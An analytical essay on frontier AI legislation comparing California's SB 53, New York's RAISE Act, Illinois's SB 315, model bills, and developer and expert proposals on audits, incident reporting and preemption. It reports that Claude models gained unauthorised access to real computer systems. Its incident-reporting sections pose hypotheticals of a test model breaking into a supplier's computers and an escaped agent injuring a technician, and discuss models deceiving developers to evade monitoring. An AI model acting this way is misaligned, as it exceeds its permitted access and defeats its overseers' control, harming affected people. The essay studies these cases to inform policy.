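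Green-Lowe's account of the Center's achievements, from the same spring, lists 406 meetings with congressional offices but no sponsor for the model bill. He says three offices accepted the Center's edits to bills of their own, none of which passed. He did not expect quick success. In his view, Congress had been ready to act in the spring of 2023, after warnings from prominent AI researchers and executives, but safety advocates had no draft bill to offer. The model bill was meant to be available the next time Congress was ready to act.

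Center for AI Policy's *AI Policy Weekly #77* reported that the Center's staff were winding down and had just finished estimating what its model bill would cost government and industry. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* attributed the closure to a lack of funding. A campaign group's text can lose its drafters within weeks, so it may not get the decades of answers and corrections that an institution can provide for an official model law.

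In July 2026, some of the Center's ideas reappeared in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act*, a bill by California Republican Jay Obernolte for federal oversight of frontier AI. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), the government would license independent verifiers, and each very large developer would have to retain one. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the government, which could then consider an emergency order.

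This system of private verification, supervised by officials and backed by emergency powers, closely resembles the Center's 2025 design. One difference is that the verifier would assess the developer continuously, whereas the Center's auditor certifies a model before release. There is no evidence that Obernolte's staff worked from the Center's text. Many people had proposed independent audits by 2026, and Illinois legislators had already passed a bill requiring them.

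Most state legislatures had finished their sessions by July 2026, so the first real test of the Future of Life Institute's bills will come in 2027. California and New York had included neither permits nor strict liability in their own frontier statutes.

Utah enacted an AI statute in March 2024 with an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a learning laboratory and temporary regulatory mitigation. ALEC's model act has the same design, which ALEC appears to have taken from Utah. The act refers once to a "demonstration period" without defining it, which looks like a leftover from another document. Utah's statute should therefore probably not be counted as a success for the model act.

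### How often legislators copy

In 2019, USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published *Copy, Paste, Legislate*, an investigation into bills written by outside groups. They used software to compare known model texts with nearly a million bills from the 50 states and Congress. The investigation found that over eight years, legislators introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from models, and more than 2,100 became law. ALEC was among the most successful groups, with nearly 2,900 bills based on its models introduced between 2010 and 2018 and more than 600 passed.

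About 1% of the bills the journalists examined were copied from models, and roughly one in five of the copies became law. Copying may not have helped them pass, because a legislator may choose a model bill when the majority party already likes the idea, and an original bill might then have passed as easily. The true number of copies is probably higher, since the software could find only copies of models the journalists had collected, and could detect little when a legislator had reworded the model.

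Academic researchers have used similar methods. *The Legislative Influence Detector* (Burgess et al., 2016) first uses a search engine to find the documents most like a given bill, because comparing every pair in full would take too long. It then applies the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to find similar stretches in two DNA or protein sequences. Matching words raise a passage's score, while changed, added or missing words lower it. Replacing "developer" with "company" throughout a clause therefore lowers the score slightly but does not hide the copying.

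Burgess and colleagues found 14,137 cases in which a bill reused text from model legislation, and 45,405 in which it reused text from another bill. Legislators seem to borrow more from each other than from advocacy groups, although the comparison depends on how many model texts the researchers had. A match also does not show who copied whom, as with the Kazakh law and the CIS draft. Standard legal phrases also cause false matches, since thousands of unrelated bills end with nearly the same clause on what happens if a court strikes out one part.

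*Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) used text analysis to study which legislators relied on ALEC's model bills. These legislators tended to share the outlook of business and to lack the time and staff to develop legislation themselves. If AI bills follow the same pattern, the legislatures most likely to copy a model bill in full will be those with the fewest people to notice problems such as an undefined term ("high-capability AI model") or an exemption that remains after the act it is based on is no longer in force.

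## Guides and checklists for lawmakers

Lawmakers can't copy a drafting mistake, such as an undefined term, from a guide that has no model clauses. But such a guide is less useful to a busy legislature, because somebody still has to turn its advice into law. UN bodies have written AI guides for parliaments worldwide, and academic experts have written more technical ones. Some of the most detailed advice comes from AI developers, who would have to obey the resulting law.

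### UN guides for parliaments

On 7 October 2026, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) published *Parliaments and Artificial Intelligence*, a guidance note for parliaments and the organisations that support them. It outlines which concerns parliaments put first, how they have begun to act and what help they need. The note is for parliaments still deciding how to approach AI. UNDP's summary covers AI in general and does not single out frontier models.

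UNDP's *Harnessing AI for Human Development requires future-proofed parliaments* says the agency can also provide resources to track the effects and risks of AI, help members and committees specialise, support public hearings and improve a parliament's digital systems. The record of the chemical weapons treaty suggests that practical help of this kind may achieve more than a document. But under that treaty officials commented on the text of actual bills, which UNDP does not list among its services.

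In November 2025 UNDP helped organise a conference in Kuala Lumpur for about 200 members of parliament, staff and experts. BGIPU, the British group of the Inter-Parliamentary Union, reports that the members' declaration called for global "redlines" on the use of AI. A red line is an absolute limit, so it resembles the strictest kind of frontier AI law, but legislators cannot enact one until someone specifies what it forbids.

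UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, surveyed regulatory approaches in a 2024 consultation paper for legislators. The paper sorts AI laws into nine types, from statements of principle to rules on liability. Legislators have to decide why they want to regulate, whether the time is right and which types to combine. UNESCO also has a readiness assessment, a questionnaire covering a country's laws, economy, education, infrastructure and social conditions. A government might learn from it that the country has a data protection law but nobody to apply it to AI.

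Both UNESCO tools cover AI in general, and neither gives drafters a compute threshold or a definition of catastrophic risk. This is not a serious fault for most parliaments, because few countries have a frontier developer. Parliaments in the other countries may benefit more from rules on how schools, hospitals and the police use AI.

### The California report

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) sets out eight principles, which it sums up as "trust but verify", and takes no position on any bill. It followed a request from Governor Gavin Newsom, who asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley for advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier model safety.

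The experts ask legislators to decide what developers should disclose and to whom. They say developers reveal too little about how they obtain training data, what they do about safety, how they protect model weights, how they test models before release, and what effects models have afterwards. In a 2024 index of 14 large developers, the average scores for openness were 34% on training data, 31% on measures to reduce risk and 15% on models' effects. These scores measure disclosure, so a low score does not show that a model is unsafe.

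American drafters also have to consider the constitutional right to free speech, because a disclosure law compels a company to speak. The experts note that courts are more likely to uphold a requirement to publish facts than one to publish subjective judgments. Requiring a developer to publish its test results is therefore legally safer than requiring it to describe how dangerous its model is.

Critics fear "transparency washing", in which companies publish a lot without changing what they do. The experts agree that disclosure is often insufficient and recommend third-party evaluation. Many researchers would test models without a contract with the developer, but developers' terms of service often forbid safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. A safe harbour would protect people who test models in the public interest, but a state that also wants outsiders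 to test unreleased models needs a separate rule to give them access.

Many whistleblower laws protect employees only when they report a breach of the law. An engineer who reports that her company released a model without the tests its own safety policy requires may have no protection, because the release may be dangerous without breaking any law. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider covering good-faith reports of risk as well. Legislators must also decide whether to protect contractors. Doing so would bring in more witnesses but require companies to set up more reporting channels.

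The experts call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". They advise legislators to decide what a rule is for and then choose a measure that fits. Training computation may suit a rule about dangerous abilities, while the number of users may suit one about effects on the public. They also recommend letting officials replace the measure itself, not just revise the figure. Their principle on thresholds contains no number, so drafters still have to choose one, as California's legislature did in SB 53, which it passed a few months later.

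### Mechanisms for models in use

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, uses a hypothetical example to illustrate Caputo's objection that training thresholds ignore the computation a model uses to answer questions. An ability would normally need 10²⁶ FLOP of training, but a developer might achieve it with only 10²⁴ FLOP by having the model try each problem many times or reason for longer. That model would fall below both the EU's and California's thresholds.

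Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, lists twenty mechanisms for governing models while people use them. He divides the mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Verification includes, for example, checking the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He rates every mechanism on a four-point scale, from technology that a major provider already runs to ideas that exist only in academic papers.

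The technology behind fifteen of the twenty mechanisms is in commercial use. The top rating means only that the technology exists, and a regulator might still find it incomplete or easy to evade. The rating also assumes a cooperative provider and users with limited skills. None of the mechanisms is adequate against a provider with the resources of a state. Someone who can fine-tune a model can also remove the safeguards inside it, though controls on the provider's own platform may still work.

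Ansari considers how each mechanism would work in four settings, including regulation by a single country. A government acting alone can give orders to the companies within its reach. States acting together can also set up a shared certification body and accept each other's certificates. A legislator who wants to require a foreign provider to prove which model it is running should therefore first find out who would certify the proof.

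Moving the rules from training to use also creates new problems. Officials could require companies that rent out computers to check the identity of anyone training a large model, because such customers are few and easy to identify. But a popular model receives a vast number of requests, many of them from other programs, and monitoring those requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does.

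Lawmakers should treat the ratings with some caution, because Ansari assigned them and a second rater checked only seven. The two agreed on five and differed by one step on the others, with the second rater more pessimistic each time. Their agreement was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The ratings are good enough for a shortlist of mechanisms to investigate, but a legislature should not make a mechanism compulsory because of its rating.

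### What developers would require

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm and models that act against their developers' intentions. Developers would also have to certify that they follow the framework and, with every release, publish a system card summarizing the model's tests and safeguards. Lying about compliance would be illegal. Anthropic mentioned possible thresholds of $100 million in yearly revenue or $1 billion in yearly spending on research or equipment.

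Anthropic argued against detailed government standards because testing methods become outdated within months. It also pointed out that leading developers already published such documents voluntarily but could stop at any time, and that a law would keep them from stopping. The outline did not require outside audits or incident reporting.

Eleven months later, the company asked for much more. Anthropic (2026) would require each covered developer to publish a risk report every six months. The reports would also cover substantially riskier models that the developer uses only internally. Within six months of the law's enactment, developers would also have to engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and publish a review. To stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, an agency could rate evaluators and assign the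 highest-rated ones at random.

These duties apply only to a developer that uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train its models and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A company with $400 million in revenue and a $900 million research budget would have none of these duties, however dangerous its model. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and suggests that a threshold based on models' abilities may eventually be needed.

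Anthropic leaves the hardest decision, whether officials may stop a release, to legislators. It wants some way to block or deter dangerous models and offers several options. An agency could fine the developer, forbid new releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. The law could require the agency to ask a court first, and could let it act only on listed violations, such as an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe. Depending on how legislators combine these options, the law could range from mild to close to licensing.

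OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) outlines a federal law based on the California and New York statutes and the Illinois bill. Developers would assess severe risks, publish safety frameworks, secure their model weights, protect whistleblowers and pay for a yearly outside audit. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office, would eventually evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

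The blueprint has no compute threshold and does not define "severe risk", although the duty to assess models and the protection for whistleblowers both depend on the term. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, reviewed the blueprint clause by clause in a commentary with the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). She objects that the evaluation would have the least force when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension of the deadline instead of automatic permission.

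OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. OpenAI wants Congress to preempt state laws on the same frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. Khan worries that Congress can preempt state law in a day, while CAISI will need years to develop its tests. OpenAI's condition addresses this concern only if "in place" means that the federal system works, not just that Congress has passed it. Anthropic would allow preemption only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures it proposes, and only for the specific duties Congress had taken over.

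### Expertise and self-interest

Legislators have good reason to consult developers. As Khan acknowledges, much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies, and a public evaluator needs access to their models, knowledge of current methods and staff who have done the work. Companies also know which duties are practical because they already perform some of them. Their published safety frameworks and reports give drafters examples to work from.

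The same experience creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic describes the safety framework it proposed in 2025 as similar to its own policy and those of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. A law based on existing practice requires little change from these companies, while a new competitor has to build everything from scratch. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a "tollbooth" at the point where a start-up reaches the frontier. High thresholds would reduce the problem, but they would also exempt more models.

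Self-interest does not explain every clause. Both companies oppose blanket protection from liability, and Anthropic's options include powers that an agency could use against Anthropic's own models. A company may sincerely want regulation and still prefer a form that suits it. Anthropic preferred a federal law but endorsed SB 53, partly because it lets developers choose how to carry out their safety measures.

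Legislators may find the conflict of interest hardest to see in technical measurements, which they seldom write themselves. OpenAI's blueprint gives special importance to recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. There is no agreed way to measure this. CAISI would develop the measures with developers, relying partly on data the companies supply. If the resulting test were too easy, even a strict statute would have little effect, although no legislator had voted to weaken it.

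Khan proposes letting companies contribute but leaving the final decision to the public body, which should publish its methods and have them independently validated. She also questions the need for a new industry of private assessors. With roughly five frontier developers, the government might be able to do the assessments itself. A government assessor would not depend on the company for fees, though it would still have to recruit from the same few companies.

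### When must a developer report an incident?

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model, and the model breaks into a medical supplier's computers and copies its customer list. No one is physically harmed. An engineer notices odd network traffic on 1 March, and the company confirms the cause on 10 March. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three similar incidents, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

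Bommasani and colleagues set out four choices for legislators: which events to report, what information to include, who must report and who receives the reports. They recommend starting with a narrow list of harms and expanding it with experience. Developers would have to report, while users could do so voluntarily. If the legislature also let anyone affected report, a supplier could alert officials to a break-in even if the developer kept quiet. The developer would have to report the break-in only if the legislature had put such events on the list. The four choices do not include a deadline for reporting.

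OpenAI proposes requiring companies to report critical safety incidents, including "dangerous model behavior". A break-in seems to fit that description, but the duty covers only incidents "involving deployed models", and this model was still in testing. As Khan points out, the clause also needs a definition of an incident, a deadline, a named recipient and rules on confidentiality. Another gap concerns open-weight models, which developers cannot monitor after release.

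Anthropic supplies most of the missing details. The developer has 15 days to report after discovering an incident, or facts that would give it a reasonable belief that one had occurred. The report is due on 16 March if the odd traffic was enough to support that belief, and on 25 March if it wasn't. A court might have to decide which date applies.

But the definition probably excludes this break-in. It covers the theft or malicious alteration of model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Copying a customer list meets none of these conditions unless the model also deceived its developer in this way.

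| Question | California report | OpenAI | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is an incident? | Legislature decides, starting with a narrow list | Examples without definitions | Four defined categories |
| Who reports? | Developers must, users may | Companies | Developers above the size thresholds |
| Who receives the report? | Agencies with relevant expertise | Not stated | An agency that the legislature designates |
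| What is the deadline? | Not stated | Not stated | 15 days |
| Is the report confidential? | It can be | Not stated | Exempt from public records laws |
| Must the developer report this break-in? | Depends on the list | Apparently not | Probably not |

An agency could take a long time to write the definition. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and Khan notes that four years later officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report. A legislature could avoid some of this delay by listing unauthorised access to other people's computers in the statute, for models in testing as well as after release. The agency could then add other categories later.

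## California's SB 53 as a template for other legislatures

The incident categories and 15-day deadline in Anthropic's 2026 proposal closely match those in SB 53, the frontier AI law that California enacted in September 2025. New York and Illinois have taken far more from SB 53, and by July 2026 both had frontier AI laws written largely in its words. Governor Newsom called it a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, though it is not a model law and has no bracketed blanks for other states to fill in and no guide to enactment.

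### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his first frontier safety bill, SB 1047. According to *SB 1047*, an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the earlier bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would also have covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. From 2027, a new state body would have set the computation threshold.

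*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington research organisation CSIS, says that SB 1047 placed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power. One of the bill's most controversial provisions was a "kill switch", a requirement to be able to shut a model down completely. Newsom objected, among other things, that the bill did not address smaller developers, CIO Dive reported.

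SB 53 does little to answer that objection, since its main duties apply only to the largest companies. It differs from SB 1047 mainly in requiring much less. Developers must disclose what they do about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no standard for how much they must do. The state Senate passed an early version 37 to 0, but the bill still lost several provisions before becoming law. The committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the main cuts, which legislators made "to address opposition concerns".

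| Subject | Earlier version | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Changes to the definition of a covered developer | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, with yearly advice from a department |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for a state office |
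| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees only |

One change made the bill stricter by lowering the threshold for catastrophic risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had set it at more than 100 deaths, and the enacted law sets it at 50 deaths or serious injuries.

Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the narrower bill, and three others wanted further amendments. Anthropic supported the bill. A state that copies the final text also copies the concessions, even if the groups that wanted them have no influence there. UNCITRAL's guides to enactment record the drafters' reasons for this kind of choice. The nearest equivalent for SB 53 is the committee's list of what legislators removed, which gives only one general reason for the removals.

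### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) classifies developers by training compute and revenue. A company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates together also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. Counting affiliates stops a rich parent company from avoiding those duties by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales. But a laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no product would not count as large, however capable its model.

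A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on ten subjects. These include how it decides whether a model's abilities are dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risk from models it uses only internally. The law does not specify what the developer's policy on each subject must be. A developer could set a very high threshold for calling a model dangerous and would probably still comply if its framework described that threshold.

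The developer must then follow its own framework, and the state can penalise it if it doesn't. But the developer can change the framework, and even weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. Smaller developers need to report only a few facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. They must send summaries of these assessments for models in internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

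SB 53's duty to report incidents covers theft of a model's weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole the most capable model in California, the developer would not have to report it under the bill until somebody was hurt. The committee's list of concessions also includes this limit.

The whistleblower section protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal or other retaliation, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel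 and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

This provision does not cover an engineer who notices a danger while working on something else. She can rely only on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

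### New York replaces its own text

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. That version was closer to SB 1047. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, the same two thresholds as SB 1047. It also prohibited developers from releasing a model they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* notes that the attorney general could have sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

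Governor Kathy Hochul revised New York's RAISE Act through a chapter amendment. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, describe this procedure as a way for the governor to sign a bill instead of vetoing it, with changes that the legislature passes afterwards. Hochul signed RAISE on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original article with a new one that takes much of its wording from California's SB 53. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the law firm Morrison Foerster expects this to ease compliance for large developers that work in several states.

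The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, uses the same two size thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk and four kinds of incident as California's SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original amounts.

New York's version of SB 53 leaves out the whistleblower section and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to administer the law from January 2027. Large developers must register with the office every two years, name their main owners and share its operating costs. The office can write rules and may consider extra reporting duties, a much broader power than SB 53 gives any California agency.

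Lawyers mention the reporting deadline more than any other difference between the California and New York laws, but their accounts of it vary. Pozza and colleagues contrast New York's 72 hours with California's 15 days. CSIS also gives New York's deadline as 72 hours and describes only California's as depending on severity, but the New York statute also sets a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. Berman and Oberfield say the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Under the amended statute, they can also start earlier, when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

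Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control during a test and starts a laboratory machine, which breaks a technician's arm. By noon on 2 June the developer has good reason to suspect the agent, and at noon on 9 June it confirms the cause. Illinois counts 72 hours from reasonable belief only, so it would require a report by noon on 5 June. New York probably would too, but its clause says the 72 hours run from reasonable belief "or" from learning of the incident, so a developer might argue for noon on 12 June. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, so the report is due on 17 June if the suspicion counts as discovery and on 24 June if only the confirmation does. If the agent were still loose and threatening lives, all three states would require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours of discovering the danger.

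### Illinois combines the two

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) and the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) both describe it as modelled on the California and New York laws, and its wording supports that description. It combines California's clause on safety frameworks and most of California's whistleblower section with New York's 72-hour deadline and registration scheme.

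Illinois even copied a drafting mistake from New York. New York's act penalises anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without registering, but it defines only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". The Illinois act has the same undefined term in the same clause. This is much stronger evidence of direct copying than the phrase shared by Kazakhstan's AI law and the CIS model law, which both could have taken from an older text.

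New York also seems to have copied a cross-reference from California that doesn't fit its own act. Its confidentiality clause protects assessments of internal models made under the act's transparency section, which is where California put the duty to send them, but New York moved that duty to a different section. In Illinois, the public records exemption for whistleblowers' reports refers to Section 30, but the whistleblower section is Section 20. Courts can usually interpret a law as intended despite errors like these, but an employee deciding whether to report her employer might not want to rely on that.

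A less visible change, to whistleblower protection, could matter more. California's whistleblower section has its own definitions, which cover danger from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models. Illinois uses one set of definitions for the whole act, so its section covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. California's section would protect an employee who warned that a smaller model could help someone make a nerve agent, but in Illinois she would apparently have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. The Illinois section also omits California's rule on the burden of proof.

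The table compares the three statutes.

| Subject | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | Death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same | Same |
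| Incident report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Required outside audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
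| Whistleblower section | Yes, for risk staff | No | Yes, for risk staff |
| Registration | No | Every two years | Yearly |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

The Illinois act delays its safety framework requirement until 1 January 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* omits this delay, saying that most of the act starts in January 2027 and only the audits wait until 2028. The delay may make little practical difference to large developers, since they already need a framework for California.

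### Audits in Illinois but not in California or New York

According to CSIS, legislators in California and New York dropped mandatory audits because of opposition. The first version of California's SB 53 had no audit requirement. Legislators added one in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's initial bill required audits, but the requirement met "fierce opposition" and was not in the text that Hochul signed. Developers must still describe how they use outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

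It is less clear why Illinois kept the duty. The 2028 start date may have helped. MultiState points out that it gives prospective auditors about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. But the late start cannot be the whole explanation, because California's audits would have started even later, in 2030, and legislators there removed them anyway.

A more likely reason is timing in another sense. By 2026 California's law already required the largest developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, so an Illinois bill without audits would have added little. Industry opinion had also moved. OpenAI's and Anthropic's earlier proposals or policies did not depend on a legal duty to hire auditors, but in 2026 both companies asked for some form of compulsory outside review. The bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, also said it had support from both parties (Illinois Senate Democrats,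 *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*).

The audit that Illinois requires is also fairly mild. Each year a large developer must hire an outside firm with experience in frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may insist that the auditor read them on the premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

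The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. A company could pass by carefully following a weak framework and get a worse report for imperfectly following an ambitious one, which gives developers a reason to promise less. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, such as whether the people responsible for safety have real authority. An honest account of those controls could be more useful than the verdict on compliance.

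### Stricter and looser copies

Other bills use SB 53's structure with different duties. CSIS compared two that were still at an earlier stage in June 2026, so they do not yet show what a legislature will accept. Massachusetts S. 2630 leaves audits optional, as California does. Michigan's HB 4668 would require them, but it was not close to passing, and CSIS suggests the requirement could be dropped, as California's was.

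Illinois's SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, has a different purpose from SB 53 but closely follows part of its text. SB 53's first findings describe AI's promise for medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science. The Illinois bill has almost the same sentence, with agriculture in place of wildfires and "Illinoisans" in place of "Californians".

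The duties in SB 3261 are much stricter. A large frontier developer would be barred from using or deploying a model if doing so would pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk, a rule similar to the one New York had just removed. The theft of a frontier model's weights would be reportable even if nobody is hurt. The bill also extends the framework idea to child safety. A chatbot provider with at least $25 million in yearly revenue and a service with a million monthly users would have to publish a plan for preventing serious harm to minors, including self-harm. HB 4705, a House bill with the same title, also includes outside audits, according to the Illinois General Assembly's synopsis, so legislators had more than one audit proposal before them that session.

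SB 3261 therefore copies much of SB 53's wording but departs from its substance by restoring some of the restrictions California's legislators had avoided. Software that counts matching passages, like the programs researchers have used on model bills, would detect the shared wording but not this departure.

### Federal drafts and preemption

The states wrote these laws while the federal government was trying to stop them. CSIS recounts the main attempts. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. That December President Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge such laws in court and outlining limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would preempt existing and future state AI laws. According to IAPP, RAISE was the first major state AI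 law to pass after the December order.

Preemption can leave a gap if Congress removes state duties without creating federal ones. In 2025, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, addressed this with a draft statute that would preempt state law and impose federal transparency duties on frontier developers. Safety advocates would get a national rule, and companies would have only one rule to follow. The Great American AI Act, which is part of the same debate, appeared in June 2026 as a discussion draft, a text that members of Congress circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Neither text had become law by early October 2026, so the state statutes remained the binding rules.

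Whether such a trade is fair depends on whether what Congress adds can replace what it takes away. A federal duty to publish a safety framework could reasonably replace state duties to publish one. It would be a poor replacement for a state law on AI in hiring or health insurance, because a framework on catastrophic risk does not help a rejected job applicant. The federal duty could also be weaker than the state duty it displaces. If Congress copied SB 53 and preempted all other state laws on frontier safety, Illinois's audit requirement would end before the first audit took place.

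The California, New York and Illinois laws already offer an alternative to preemption, because each lets a developer meet some or all of its state duties by complying with an equivalent federal rule. In California and New York this applies only to incident reports, and New York still requires a copy of each report. Illinois accepts compliance with a designated federal rule in place of its whole act, provided that the rule requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's. A strong federal law could therefore remove much of the duplication without preemption, but one that lacked such audits would leave the Illinois duties in force. Illinois legislators presumably wanted that result, while supporters of preemption want to avoid it.

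### A common standard or a patchwork

The first argument for letting states copy one another is that the three laws have much in common. A developer can write one framework on the same ten subjects and publish it for all three states. Where the deadlines differ, a report that meets the shortest one will usually meet the others. New York replaced its own definitions with California's within a year, without any treaty, commission or order from Congress. A start-up that trains no model above 10²⁶ FLOP has no duties under any of these laws, and the companies with the heavier duties can afford lawyers, so Engine's warning that start-ups face a dozen sets of rules has little force here.

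CSIS adds that states are useful test beds for Congress, since the strictest proposals, such as the kill switch, failed, while more modest ones that resemble existing industry practice became law. So far, Congress can learn from the states which rules legislatures will pass, but much less about how those rules affect safety. New York's law and most of Illinois's have not taken effect, and California's emergency office is not due to publish its first summary of incidents until January 2027.

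Opponents have a better argument than the paperwork, which is that the strictest state sets the rule for every developer that operates nationwide. California's legislature considered compulsory audits and removed them, but companies based in San Francisco will still need them from 2028 because of a requirement in Illinois, where Californians cannot vote. It is reasonable to want Congress to make that decision on a subject that affects national security.

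The laws may also diverge, since they lack the instructions to judges and the official comments that come with uniform acts. New York's office can add reporting duties by regulation. Each attorney general can decide which changes to a framework are "material". A single failure to follow a framework could bring a first penalty of up to $1 million in each of the three states. Large developers must also send sensitive summaries about unreleased models to three state offices, and a foreign government could try to hack any of them.

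California and Illinois have accepted part of this reasoning. California's SB 53 preempts city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois's SB 315 gives the state exclusive power to regulate frontier models. It is hard to argue that a separate rule for Los Angeles would be a nuisance but that separate rules for California and Illinois never could be.

The predicted patchwork of state laws has mostly not developed yet. The three existing laws use matching definitions, the conflicts between them are small, and a developer can obey all three at once. A patchwork could develop if ten more states each add a duty, as Illinois did, or start changing the definitions. Congress could remove much of the present duplication with a smaller step than displacing state law. A federal office could take one incident report within 72 hours and pass it to every state that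 requires one. The company would then fill in only one form, and the states would keep their audits and penalties.

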